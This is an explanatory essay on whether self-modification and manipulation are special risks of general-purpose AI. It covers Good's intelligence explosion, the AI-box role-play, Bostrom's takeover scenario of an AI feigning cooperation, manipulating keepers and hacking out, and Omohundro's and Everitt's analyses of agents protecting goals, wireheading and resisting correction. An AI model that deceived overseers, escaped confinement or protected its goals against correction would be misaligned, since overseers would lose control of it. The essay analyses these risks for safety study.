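# Are self-modification and manipulation of people extra safety concerns for a general-purpose AI?

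## What counts as reprogramming itself or manipulating people?

Writers on AI risk have long treated self-modification and manipulation as dangerous abilities in their own right. An AI modifies itself when it changes what determines its own later behaviour, such as its code or its memory. It manipulates people when it influences them by bypassing or weakening their reasoning. The question of whether these abilities add to the danger mainly concerns general-purpose AI, which can do a wide range of intellectual tasks, not only the one its makers had in mind.

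Designing software and talking to people are both intellectual tasks, so an AI that is good at most intellectual tasks will presumably be good at these two. It is therefore not obvious that either ability needs a warning separate from the general one about capable AI. In a 1965 passage quoted in Yampolskiy (2015), *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, the mathematician I. J. Good reasoned similarly that a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines. But he concluded that machine design was different from the other activities because it would change all of them, since the better machine could go on to design a better one still.

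### Capability, propensity and access

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the field, distinguishes between a model and a system. A model, such as GPT-5, is a trained network whose responses depend on its weights, which are numbers set during training. A system, such as ChatGPT, combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. The software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions is its scaffold, which some researchers call a harness.

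Ordinary task performance means doing the work a user sets, judged by the quality of the result. In *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics*, Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues distinguish how well a system achieves its task from the internal goal or metric it runs on, and they trace many safety problems to a mismatch between the two. A high score on a coding test shows that an AI can write code, but not whether it would edit its own code unasked or could access that code.

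An AI system's capability, propensity and access are different things. Its capability is what it can do when it tries or is told to. For example, an AI sales assistant might be able to write a misleading pitch that sells when asked for one. Its propensity is how often it does something without being told to. The assistant might invent a false deadline in one conversation out of fifty when asked only to sell. Its access is what it is permitted and connected to act on. The assistant might be able to message customers itself, or only to show drafts to a manager.

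The European Union's code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models, published among the *AI Act Documents*, makes nearly the same division, but uses the broader term "affordances" instead of "access". Its list of capabilities includes the ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive, and the ability to self-improve or modify the environment a model runs in. It puts the tendency to use such abilities harmfully under a separate heading, propensities. Google DeepMind's experiments give some support for this separation, because how often a model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how well it changed minds. For self-modification, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues similarly distinguish a system's disposition to self-modify from its access to its own code. A model that programs very well but has no permission to write to its own files is less of a self-modification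 concern than a mediocre programmer that has it.

### Forms of self-modification

*Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of programs that write software and learn from doing so, ranks changes to an agent by how deep they go. The shallowest are changes to the resources it can draw on, such as memory and tools, followed by changes to the code that organises its work and then to the model's weights. Changes to the training process that produces the weights go deeper still, as does the design of a successor, a new AI system that an earlier one helps to design or train.

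The shallowest form of self-modification is saving a note, as when a coding assistant records where a project keeps its tests and reads the note a week later. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) excludes an agent that appends every interaction to a memory store, because nothing directs the accumulation, but an agent that chooses which lessons to keep does qualify. Agents can also accumulate skills this way. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes Voyager, an agent for the game Minecraft that wrote small programs, tested them and stored the ones it could reuse. Its library grew while the underlying model stayed the same.

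Scaffold changes go further, because they alter how the AI works and not just what it has available. An agent might rewrite its standing instructions, or the code that decides when it checks its answers. Much of an agent's performance depends on the scaffold, as *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (2026) points out, while the model itself is often frozen. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a research system, each version rewrites the scaffold, and the resulting versions can become parents of later ones. A person can read a scaffold change line by line, but an update to the weights changes a very large set of numbers, and reading them reveals little about what the AI will now do. *SIA* (2026) presents a system that both edits its scaffold and updates its weights.

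One level deeper, the AI changes how weights are set, such as which examples go into training, what earns a reward or how the optimiser runs. Huxiu's *递归自我改进(RSI)成为AI界新焦点，风险与监管方案引发讨论* (2026), a commentary from the Chinese business press, reports that OpenAI used early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex to monitor and debug that model's own training. In successor design, the AI works on a system that will replace it. Scribner's *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (2026) cites an OpenAI employee who described the training of new experimental models as largely automated, with AI systems running the experiments and humans directing them.

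The depth of a change is only a rough guide to its risk. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* rates writing new skills as a medium risk, an agent's editing of its own instructions as high, and weight updates as very high. These ratings are based on judgement rather than measurement. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, instead ranks changes made during use by how long they last. A revised answer disappears when the task ends, the weight adjustments some systems make on the fly last for a session, and changes to the scaffold accumulate indefinitely. A bad line in a memory file can therefore outlast a change to the weights, which is a problem for anyone who guards only the weights.

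In 2026, AI agents routinely save notes and skills, and it is also common for them to rewrite parts of their scaffold. A product's weights usually stay fixed while people use it, and developers update them between versions, often by further training. Inside the companies, AI also works on training and on successor models. By May 2026, Claude had written over 80% of Anthropic's merged code. In nearly all the research that Chen and colleagues survey, an automatic signal scores the changes and people audit the outcome. They add that outsiders know what the leading companies do only from what those companies publish, so the most advanced cases may not be publicly known.

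### Modification, improvement and recursion

A program can modify itself without improving. Yampolskiy's example is a computer virus that rewrites its own code to avoid detection but keeps the same underlying algorithm. Self-improvement is a change that raises performance, and the gains often stop quickly. Yampolskiy describes a program that optimises other programs for speed and then takes its own source code as input. The first pass might make it 20% faster and the second 3%, with no further gains after a few more. Recursive self-improvement requires that the system also become better at improving itself.

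*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four kinds of change, using the example of a coding agent that keeps submitting untested patches. If the agent reminds itself to test the current patch, the adjustment is temporary. If it adds a permanent instruction to run tests first, it has modified itself, and probably improved. If it revises the rule that picks its training examples, so that later training includes more corrected cases of missed tests, it has changed how it learns. Finally, the agent might change its procedure for revising such rules. It used to adjust one rule according to a count of failures, but now it searches over several candidate rules, and it keeps this new procedure for later rounds. Pu and colleagues call only this last case "recursive". Their usage is close to that of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early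 theorist of the subject. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), he meant self-improvement that expands the capacity to improve, and not just performance on tasks.

Most public debate uses a plainer definition of recursive self-improvement. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) defines it as an AI designing and creating a better AI, which then creates a better one in turn. Scribner adds that this must happen without human guidance, while Pu and colleagues allow human approval to remain part of the process. The difference matters when a company announces that it has reached the milestone, because a system that still needs human approval could meet Pu and colleagues' definition but not Scribner's.

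It is also unclear what "self" refers to. Yampolskiy asks what has improved if each generation replaces most of the code, and suggests describing the process as a system creating a different system that is better at the same goals. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, raises the question again for current models, which depend on some outside signal to evaluate their work. By Chen and colleagues' definition, a system improves only relative to whatever evaluates it. They cite a study of literary translation, covering nine models and seven language pairs, in which rounds of self-revision mostly improved fluency, style and terminology. Gains in adequacy, meaning whether the translation carries the meaning of the original, were smaller and less consistent. The models in that study revised only their drafts, but an AI that rewrote its scaffold to score well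 with a similar evaluator could end up more polished and no more accurate.

### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and coercion

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines persuasion as any influence directed at changing a person's beliefs or behaviour. Rational persuasion is open about its aims, offers facts and reasons, and leaves the person free to reject them. Manipulation deliberately bypasses or wears down the person's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. Deception is manipulation that deliberately causes false beliefs. Coercion is a separate category and means forcibly narrowing a person's options.

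"Deliberately" is an awkward word to apply to a language model. The European code omits it and defines deception as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others. This definition seems better for judging risk, since a tester can observe behaviour but can only guess at intention.

Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation either. According to *Interpersonal Manipulation*, counterexamples have seriously undermined the accounts based on hidden influence, subverted autonomy and bypassed rationality. For example, a politician might quote scripture so that religious voters will think the politician is one of them. This works only if the voters reason from the quotation to that conclusion, so it doesn't bypass their reasoning. The most influential rival account treats manipulation as trickery, an attempt to get someone to violate what the manipulator thinks are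 the norms of belief, desire or emotion. *Interpersonal Manipulation* finds fault with that too. The working definition still holds if "weakening" includes cases where people reason properly from material chosen to mislead them, though it will leave some hard cases.

An AI that gives only true arguments is still manipulative if it presents one side while posing as a neutral adviser, because the reader then takes the selection for the whole picture. A campaign leaflet is just as selective, but readers expect that and allow for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) includes a similar tactic, exaggerating the advantages of one option, among those available to someone who has failed to persuade with reasons and will not use force.

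The same list includes charm. Flattery that only pleases is not persuasion, because it doesn't aim to change what someone believes or does. It becomes manipulation when it lowers someone's guard, as when an AI praises an investor's judgement and then proposes a bad investment. Sycophancy, such as habitually telling users that their work is excellent, falls between these cases. A model may pick it up in training because people reward it. DarkBench, a test of AI systems, counts sycophancy as a manipulative design pattern, but it is less clear whether sycophancy meets a definition of manipulation that requires a deliberate attempt.

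A threat can work even when the victim reasons well. If an AI threatens to publish someone's private messages unless they hand over a password, complying may be the best option the threat leaves them. This is coercion, and if the AI is bluffing, it is also deception. Read literally, the broad definition of persuasion includes threats. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in politics*, instead treats persuasion, manipulation, coercion and physical force as distinct forms of power, but warns that they are hard to tell apart. A safety test that looked only for manipulation could miss a model that made threats.

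Last, a health app learns that a user takes a pill when reminded at breakfast but ignores reminders at noon, so it sends them at breakfast. The app influences the user partly through timing rather than reasons. Still, the user wants to take the pill, knows what the reminder is for and can ignore it. This is a nudge, a change in how a choice is presented, which Akbulut and colleagues distinguish from manipulation. A shopping app that learned when the same user was too tired to think clearly, and sent its offers then, would use the same technique to bypass the user's judgement.

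### Three ways an ability can add risk

An ability can add risk by causing harm directly, by increasing the AI's other abilities, or by weakening safeguards. A safeguard is anything that keeps an AI's behaviour acceptable, such as training, testing, monitoring, human review or shutdown.

Translation is a useful baseline for comparison. It can do direct harm, since a mistranslated dosage could injure a patient. That danger is greater in languages that are rare in the training data, where the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that current systems underperform. A fraudster can also use translation to write to victims in a language the fraudster does not speak. Better translation lets an AI read foreign papers, but it does little to improve the AI's other abilities, such as chemistry, or its ability to improve its own translation. An AI could use another language to get a message past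 a reviewer who reads only English, but the reviewer could run the message through another translator. Most skills have roughly this profile. When summarising contracts or drawing diagrams does harm, the harm comes from the work itself, which someone can check.

Editing a configuration file injures nobody directly, but self-modification can give an AI a better scaffold that raises its performance on every task, and any change can undercut earlier checks. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues warn that a late modification may void all the effort spent on validating a system, and Yampolskiy notes that a proof of safety holds only for the particular code it covers. Manipulation harms people directly. It can also weaken oversight, because some of the people an AI talks to are safeguards, such as the reviewer who approves a change or the operator who can shut the system down. Manipulation adds less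 to the AI's other abilities, unless the AI can talk someone into granting it more access.

Self-modification and manipulation draw on skills that an AI also uses for ordinary work, so they are less self-contained than a skill like translation. An AI that can repair a company's payroll program has most of what it needs to edit its own scaffold. The difference is which files it can write to. Similarly, a good tutor has to work out what a student believes and wants. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues observe that modelling other minds in this way may be crucial for an AI to act safely around people, but may also make it more able to deceive or manipulate them.

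## Why were these two abilities singled out?

Self-modification and manipulation became concerns for different reasons. The concern about self-modification goes back to Good's argument about machines that design machines. Manipulation became a concern because some people hoped to make a dangerous AI safe by confining it to a computer with only a text link to its makers.

### Good's argument about machine design

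Good had the idea before his famous 1965 passage. In 1959, in lines that Muehlhauser (2012) quotes, he wrote that people could put a good enough machine to work designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow in which machines took over all the problems of science and technology. Good thought this might end in utopia or in human extermination, and that the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings".

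The version that later writers repeat comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). It has four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
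4. Those machines would be better designers in turn, so the improvements would continue and leave human intelligence far behind.

Good did not write out the last step, but his "intelligence explosion" depends on it.

Much of this follows from the definition. The first ultraintelligent machine would presumably be the best machine people had managed to design, so a designer much better than people should be able to improve on it, unless it was already close to the best possible. One gap in the argument is that Good compares the machine with any single person, whereas large organisations design computers. A machine that was better at design than every individual engineer might still work more slowly than a company full of them, though its owners could run many copies.

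Repeating the process also costs money. The 1965 passage leaves this out, but Good had discussed the costs in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. One with the intelligence of a human baby would cost many times more, but a further "small percentage increase in cost" would produce a baby Newton or better. People could then educate this machine, explain to it how it was built and have it design a successor that was larger and "far more economical". Good assumed, without real evidence, that genius costs only slightly more than ordinary intelligence and that the next machine would be cheaper for its size.

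If costs rise instead, the explosion may never happen, even if every machine can design a better one. Suppose each generation is 10% better at design than the last but costs twice as much to build. After ten generations, the machines would be about 2.6 times as good as the first and cost about a thousand times as much. Funding would probably have stopped by then. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky later recast Good's claim as a question about how much further growth an AI gets by reinvesting its gains in intelligence.

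Good also considered that machine intelligence might have a ceiling. Machines might be extremely useful for finding information and translating, but write only uninspired music and poetry. A brain above a certain size might be too hard to organise, as some companies and countries are. He still thought it "odds on" that no ceiling existed. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978, and in a 1965 line collected by organism.earth he thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built in the twentieth century. Those forecasts were wrong, but that doesn't undermine the argument, which is about what happens once the machine exists.

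Good wrote mostly about machines designing their successors. He brought in self-modification because a selfish machine might not wish to design its own replacement, so people could let it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. Later writers made self-improvement the main route to an intelligence explosion. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that Yudkowsky co-founded, restates Good's argument in its *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*, where the explosion comes from a machine recursively improving its own intelligence. MIRI also accepts Steve Omohundro's argument that an AI with almost any goal would have a reason to improve itself.

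Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people would ever need to make, but he added a condition that quotations often omit. As Gizmodo quotes it, the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good was relying on the machine's advice for safety, and that advice is only useful if the machine isn't manipulating the people who ask for it.

### The AI in a box

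One precaution, which writers on AI risk call boxing, is to keep the AI away from the internet and from robots and let it only exchange text with its makers. Yudkowsky argued against it in 2002 on the grounds that "Humans are not secure." Someone has to read the AI's answers for it to be useful, and that person can take physical actions, has passwords, and may have the authority to change the restrictions. So an AI limited to text can still affect the world if it can get that person to act.

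Yudkowsky offered to test by role-play the objection that a person can always refuse to let an AI out. He would play the AI, a doubter would play the gatekeeper, and the two would type to each other in a private chat for at least two hours. If the gatekeeper had not let him out by the end, Yudkowsky would pay a small sum. He played Nathan Russell for $10 in March 2002 and David McFadzean for $20 that July, and both let him out. People then began offering stakes of thousands of dollars. In a passage quoted in the wiki article *AI-box experiment*, Yudkowsky recalls playing three more games, winning the first and losing the next two. He stopped because he didn't like the person he turned into when he started to lose.

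After the second game, Yudkowsky wrote down a set of rules. The gatekeeper may resist by any means, including being illogical or dropping out of character. A release counts only if the gatekeeper makes it knowingly and voluntarily, so tricking someone into typing "You are out" doesn't count. Neither player may offer the other real money or favours to change the decision. Other rules help the AI. The gatekeeper must keep talking until the time is up and can't consult friends. The person playing the AI also decides the results of any test, so if the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI can supply one that works.

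Both players must also keep the conversation secret and reveal only the outcome. Yudkowsky's reason is that anyone who read a transcript could say they would never have fallen for it. The secrecy makes some sense because he was attacking the claim that nothing an AI typed could ever change a determined person's mind, and a single release of the AI is a counterexample, whatever the method.

But without transcripts, nobody else can tell why the gatekeepers gave in. One of them might have let the AI win so that people would take the danger seriously, which is a good reason to lose a role-play but not one a real AI could use. Readers also have to take Yudkowsky's word that he kept to the ban on real-world inducements. There were only five games, all with Yudkowsky as the AI and volunteers as gatekeepers, and he calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". They are a reason not to rely on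 one gatekeeper's confidence, but we can't use them to estimate how often a gatekeeper would fail. He suggested trying a committee of gatekeepers, which would have been closer to how a careful laboratory might work.

MIRI gives two other reasons to doubt boxing, and neither depends on the AI manipulating anyone. An AI is more useful with internet access, so its owners will be tempted to provide it. Also, once one group has built such an AI, others will follow, and nobody can expect all of them to keep theirs confined.

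### Bostrom's six superpowers

The philosopher Nick Bostrom included both abilities in a single scenario in *Superintelligence* (2014). He supposed that an AI wanted to take over the world, leaving aside why, and listed six skills that would let it succeed. He called each skill a "superpower" if the AI was good enough at it. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a guide written for an online reading group, this means the AI would have to substantially exceed the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation.

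| Superpower | What it is for in the takeover story |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Raising the AI's own intelligence |
| Strategising | Achieving distant goals and overcoming intelligent opponents |
| Social manipulation | Talking its keepers into releasing it, recruiting human helpers, swaying states and organisations |
| Hacking | Escaping through security flaws, stealing computing power and money, hijacking infrastructure or military robots |
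| Technology research | Creating weapons and surveillance, and eventually colonising space |
| Economic productivity | Earning money to buy influence, services and hardware |

In the story, researchers build a "seed AI" that can improve itself with their help. Once it is better than they are at designing AI, it improves rapidly and develops whichever superpowers it still lacks. It then plans in secret while pretending to cooperate. If its makers have confined it, it persuades them to give it an internet connection or hacks its way out. It also persuades or pays people to do physical work for it. When it no longer needs secrecy, it acts openly, perhaps by killing everyone with a weapon it has developed.

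Self-modification is thus the source of the AI's other powers, while manipulation has a narrower role. Manipulation matters most while the AI still depends on people, and hacking can often achieve the same result. Manipulating people also need not take exceptional skill. Bostrom retells a scenario of Yudkowsky's in which an AI designs a primitive nanotechnology, orders the ingredients from laboratories and needs one person to mix them. Bostrom remarks that finding a gullible person online and talking them into following simple instructions takes no more than human skill.

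Bostrom also claimed that an AI could use some superpowers to obtain the others. For example, an AI that was excellent at AI research but socially inept could build itself social skills, and an excellent strategist could lead human researchers to choose to work on making it more intelligent.

One member of the reading group thought intelligence amplification was much more important than the other superpowers. Another agreed that it was probably the most important, but said a sufficiently manipulative AI could get human researchers to amplify its intelligence. Plenty of money and ordinary social skills might be enough, and the AI could get the money by hacking or working.

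I find the case for amplification stronger, because the researchers in that example help by improving the AI. Manipulation leads to the other superpowers only through amplification. Persuading people can let an AI use what they already know and control, which may be a great deal, but it can't directly give the AI an ability that nobody has. Still, an AI that is brilliant at AI research needs computers and permission to use them, and people control both.

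Amplification may also be slower than Bostrom's story suggests. Another member of the group pointed out that an AI might have to relearn what it knew each time it changed its own architecture. The delay could be long enough for a competing project to take off.

### Acting through people

After ChatGPT appeared, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, returned to the idea of acting through people. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, he argued that an AI with no robotic body could do enormous harm by manipulating people. It might learn from its conversations how best to influence their emotions and beliefs.

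In his *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio added that an AI could pay people. The AI would not need to surpass humans at everything. One that was good with language but useless at robotics could form a manipulative emotional bond with someone, or hire them. He wrote that some people are very suggestible, and that organised criminals would probably carry out well-paid tasks without knowing that their client was an AI. He also doubted that an air gap, which cuts a computer off from every network, would be enough on its own, because the operators would still have to talk to the AI and could be influenced. By then, hundreds of millions of people were already talking to ChatGPT, so the sealed box of 2002 was a poor description of how companies used AI.

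Paying someone is not in itself manipulation. A courier who accepts a fair price to deliver a parcel has made a sound decision, even if the client is an AI. To stop an AI from acting through people, its developers would therefore have to limit its access to money and to people it could hire, as well as its ability to manipulate. Manipulation matters more when an honest offer would fail because the task is obviously harmful or the person's job is to refuse. Bengio suggested that a committee, not one person, should decide what to ask a powerful new AI in its first tests. A manipulative AI would then have to win over several people, any of whom might alert the others.

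### Does more intelligence mean more power?

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, reviewed Bostrom's book in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014). According to MIRI's (2015) summary, Davis accused Bostrom of treating intelligence as "a potentially infinite quantity with a well-defined, one-dimensional value" and of wrongly assuming that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power.

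Bostrom had supported that assumption with human evolution, in which a fairly small improvement in the brain led to our dominance over other animals. Davis answered that a much larger increase in brain size and complexity had come before humans appeared, and had no such effect. Bostrom said a superintelligence would be to us as a man is to a mouse. Davis asked whether it might instead be like an elephant to a mouse, since elephants have far larger brains than mice but don't run the world.

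*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, a 2018 forum post, develops the complaint about a single quantity by separating three meanings of "intelligence" in Bostrom's book: the ability to do most human cognitive tasks, a quantity that one number can measure, and skill at prediction and planning. Bostrom needs the first meaning to conclude that a superintelligence would be good at building AI, since that is a task people can do. He needs the second to conclude that growth would be explosive. If the level of intelligence, *I*, grows in proportion to itself, then *dI/dt = kI*, and *I* grows exponentially. But if intelligence is a collection of separate skills, there may be no single *I* to put in the equation. The post suggests that the first meaning makes all six superpowers likely but a rapid takeoff very unlikely, while the second does the reverse.

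One commenter replied that an AI could improve several skills at once, so the single number is a distraction. I think this is right about Good's argument, which requires only that the AI keep getting better at designing AI and at whatever that depends on. The takeover story requires other skills too, and an AI could become much better at writing training code without becoming any better at changing people's minds, especially if persuasion takes practice on real people. Bostrom claims that an AI that is good enough at AI research could build itself the missing social skills. This might still be true, but it doesn't follow from Good's argument.

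In *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, MIRI answered the point about power by denying that Bostrom's argument requires every large gain in intelligence to bring an equally large gain in power. People have a decisive advantage over chimpanzees even though human power is limited in important ways, and an AI could have the same kind of advantage over people without being all-powerful. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), an outside review for philanthropists, took a similar view. It accepted that being much more intelligent than humans might bring only limited benefits, but considered this unlikely.

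MIRI credits our advantage over chimpanzees to accumulated knowledge as well as intelligence, which complicates the comparison. A member of the reading group argued that people 20,000 years ago had few of our present powers, and that changes in human intelligence since then can't explain the difference. Another replied that early humans had spread across the planet, which chimpanzees never did. Both points seem fair. Intelligence gave our ancestors an early advantage, but most of what we can do now took thousands of years of shared learning and building. An AI trained on human writing starts with much of that learning, but it still has to get laboratories, money and machines from the people who own them.

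## Would an AI's goals and safety survive its own changes?

Suppose a company tests a coding assistant for a month and finds that it refuses to write malware, reports failed tests honestly and asks before it deletes files. If the assistant then rewrites its standing instructions, or saves a few hundred lessons from its daily work, those results are evidence only about the old version. A change can also affect what the test measures. If the assistant tidied up its own logging code, it might stop recording the failures that the testers count, and the next report would look better even if the assistant's behavior had not improved.

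Ordinary software updates cause the same problem, and engineers handle it by retesting. Retesting is harder when changes arrive faster than anyone can test them, and when the system being tested chooses them. Much therefore depends on which changes an AI would choose. Theorists have mostly asked whether an AI that understood what it was doing would keep its goals. Experimenters have asked whether current systems, which change themselves without much thought about goals, stay as safe as they were.

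An AI can keep its goals and still be dangerous. If its makers gave it a bad goal, they will find it harder to correct if it protects its goals well than if its goals drift.

### Why an AI might protect its goals

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that appear unless designers counteract them. They include a system's drive to improve itself and its drive to protect its goals from change.

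Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) explains the reasoning with a robot that plays chess. Making its algorithms more efficient would help it play better in every future game, so the robot would value the change highly. The same applies to a robot that sorts parcels or proves theorems, so Omohundro expected almost any goal to give a system reason to improve itself. But a change that subtly altered the chess robot's goal would also affect every future game. If the robot came to prefer checkers, it would play very little chess, which would be a terrible result by its present standards. It therefore has reason to study itself in detail and work out exactly what its goals are before it changes anything.

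Omohundro thought it hopeless to forbid self-improvement because a capable AI would treat any barrier as a problem to solve. It might, for example, build a second system to make the changes it was barred from making to itself.

The talk describes three exceptions to goal protection. An AI might have an odd goal that refers to itself, such as wanting its stored goal to read zero. It might delete parts of a goal that took up a lot of memory and that it never expected to use. Or it might adopt a real desire for revenge and show it to others to deter attacks. Only the last seems likely to be common, since it could apply to any AI that bargains with rivals.

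The argument depends on the AI predicting the consequences of a change and ranking them with a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a score. Omohundro expected advanced systems to become like this because inconsistent preferences are wasteful. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will keep paying to travel in circles, and a self-improving AI would notice the loss and fix its preferences. He may be right in the long run, but a language model that saves notes because its developers told it to could modify itself many times before it had anything like a utility function to protect.

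### Three ways to judge a change

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, formalized Omohundro's argument and found that it holds only for agents that evaluate the future in a particular way. At each step in their model, an agent acts in the world and chooses the utility function, or the whole decision rule, that it will use at the next step. Nothing limits what it can choose.

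Their example is an intelligent program that plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward between 0 and 1 after each move. The program discovers a bug that lets it type a certain command, instead of a move, to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1.

Some invented numbers make the choice concrete. Suppose the program expects an average reward of 0.6 per step if it keeps trying to win, and 0.1 per step if it stops caring about chess and moves at random. Suppose also that it discounts the future by a factor of 0.9, so each step counts 90% as much as the one before. A constant reward *r* is then worth *r* + 0.9*r* + 0.81*r* and so on, which adds up to *r*/(1 − 0.9), or 10*r*. Keeping the goal is therefore worth 6. The value of switching depends on how the program judges it:

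| How the program judges the switch | Keep the goal | Switch | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the goal it will have afterwards | 6 | 10 | It switches |
| By its present goal, without foreseeing that its play will get worse | 6 | 6 | It may do either |
| By its present goal, foreseeing that its play will get worse | 6 | 1 | It keeps the goal |

Everitt and colleagues call an agent of the first type hedonistic. They prove that the optimal choice for any such agent is to switch to a goal that is always satisfied, because it then expects a perfect score at every step. After the switch, the agent might care only about surviving to keep receiving that score, which could make it hard to stop, or it might not care whether anyone turned it off. They warn that designers who build an agent to maximise its score at each step, as is common in training by reward, risk giving it an incentive to switch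 goals in this way.

The second type, the ignorant agent, assumes that its later self will play as well as before, so the two options look equal and it could switch by accident. It would then get 1, not 6. Everitt and colleagues say that agents are typically ignorant in this way when their designers assume that an agent's actions can never affect the agent itself.

The third type, the realistic agent, foresees that its later self wouldn't try to win if it changed its goal, so it leaves the goal alone. Everitt and colleagues prove that every later version of such an agent will also act optimally according to the original goal. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had proved a weaker result, that an optimal agent could leave itself unmodified, but did not rule out equally good agents that changed themselves.

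So Omohundro's conclusion holds for an agent that foresees the effects of a change and judges them by its current goal. Even then, the proof covers only the goal. The chess program could still hack the chessboard software to report false wins, because that would change the evidence it receives without changing its utility function. A realistic agent also protects whatever goal it started with, which is good for people only if the designers got that goal right. If they made a mistake, the agent will resist their attempts to correct the goal, and if they meant it to learn its goal gradually, it may modify itself to stop learning.

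### Small mistakes that grow

Everitt and colleagues assumed that the agent always makes the best possible choice. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, found that if the agent's choices are slightly worse than that, the small error can grow exponentially.

Suppose the agent's plan at the start is within a small amount, ε, of the best available plan. That sounds safe, but the agent discounts the future, so a large loss at a distant step looks small from where it stands now. With a discount factor of γ, a loss of size δ at step *t* counts today as only γ^(*t*−1) × δ. The agent can therefore turn itself into something that loses up to ε/γ^(*t*−1) at step *t* and still be within ε of the best plan. The worst-case loss is

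min( ε/γ^(*t*−1), 1/(1−γ) ),

where the second term is everything the agent could possibly have gained.

In the chess example, γ is 0.9 and the most the program can gain is 10. If ε is 0.1, or 1% of that maximum, the worst-case loss is about 1 by step 23 and the full 10 by step 45. A more patient agent deteriorates more slowly. With γ at 0.99 and the same 1% error, it would take about 460 steps to lose everything. An agent that can't modify itself also makes mistakes, but it can't mistakenly replace itself with a worse decision-maker.

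Mistaken knowledge is less of a problem. If the agent chooses perfectly but its utility function is wrong by up to ε at each step, the most it can lose is 2ε/(1−γ), whether or not it can modify itself. With an error of 0.01 and γ at 0.9, that is 0.2 out of a possible 10, and it does not grow over time. The loss stays small because the agent never turns itself into something it considers worse, and its judgment is nearly right. Tětek and colleagues found the same for an agent with slightly wrong beliefs about the world, or one that discounts the future somewhat too steeply.

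These are worst cases, and the paper does not claim that a typical agent would do this badly. The model also leaves out human correction. If testers checked the chess program every ten steps and restored it to within 0.1 of the best plan, its worst-case loss would stay below 0.3. The result suggests that being nearly rational is not enough by itself to keep an agent on course, and that regular outside checks could make a large difference.

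### Trusting a successor

The realistic agent in the chess example knows exactly how its later self will play, but an AI building something smarter than itself can't predict its successor's actions in the same detail. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares explain, in a paper summarised in MIRI's *New report* (2015), that an AI that could do so would already be as smart as the successor. It has to reason about the successor in more general terms, much as someone who hires a grandmaster expects to win without knowing the moves.

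Early work on this problem studied agents that rely on mathematical proof. In 2013, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff considered an agent that takes an action only after proving it acceptable. The agent wants to build a successor that follows the same rule. It would like to reason that the successor will take only actions it has proved acceptable, that whatever the successor proves is true, and that its actions will therefore be acceptable.

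Löb's theorem, a result in logic, creates a problem for the middle step. It shows that a system that can prove "if X is provable in this system, then X is true" can also prove X. A system that could prove all of its own proofs reliable could therefore prove anything, including falsehoods. The agent can still trust a successor that uses a weaker set of axioms, but then each generation could prove less than the one before.

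Fallenstein and Soares did not expect real AI systems to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that an agent that works with probabilities may avoid this obstacle, but he didn't show that such an agent could trust its successors. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) sketch first results on the conditions under which the properties of agents that maximise expected utility carry over from one version to the next.

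Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, doubts that the problem needs special treatment. In Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, he imagines an AI that shares our values and reasons as well as we do. Such an AI should be able to estimate the value of creating a successor about as well as it estimates anything else. If it needed to be very sure of a change, it could work out how to become sure, as a human engineer would.

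Christiano also thinks developers would need to worry about tens of risky changes, not billions. Ten improvements of 30% each multiply to more than 13 times the original efficiency, and by then the earlier design work is obsolete. Developers could release small changes in batches with little loss of speed, and old versions could monitor new ones. The most dangerous kind of bug would change a program's goal while leaving its behavior almost exactly as intended, and Christiano expects this kind to be fairly easy to avoid.

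The suggestion about batches is useful even if one rejects the rest, because it gives people time to test each version. The starting assumption that the AI already shares our values is weaker. We could safely leave many problems to such an AI, including this one, but developers who aren't sure it shares our values can't rely on its judgement that its successor is safe. Christiano also wrote that bugs would not be catastrophic until AI did most of the work of designing AI, which is less reassuring now that AI writes most of the code at some leading companies.

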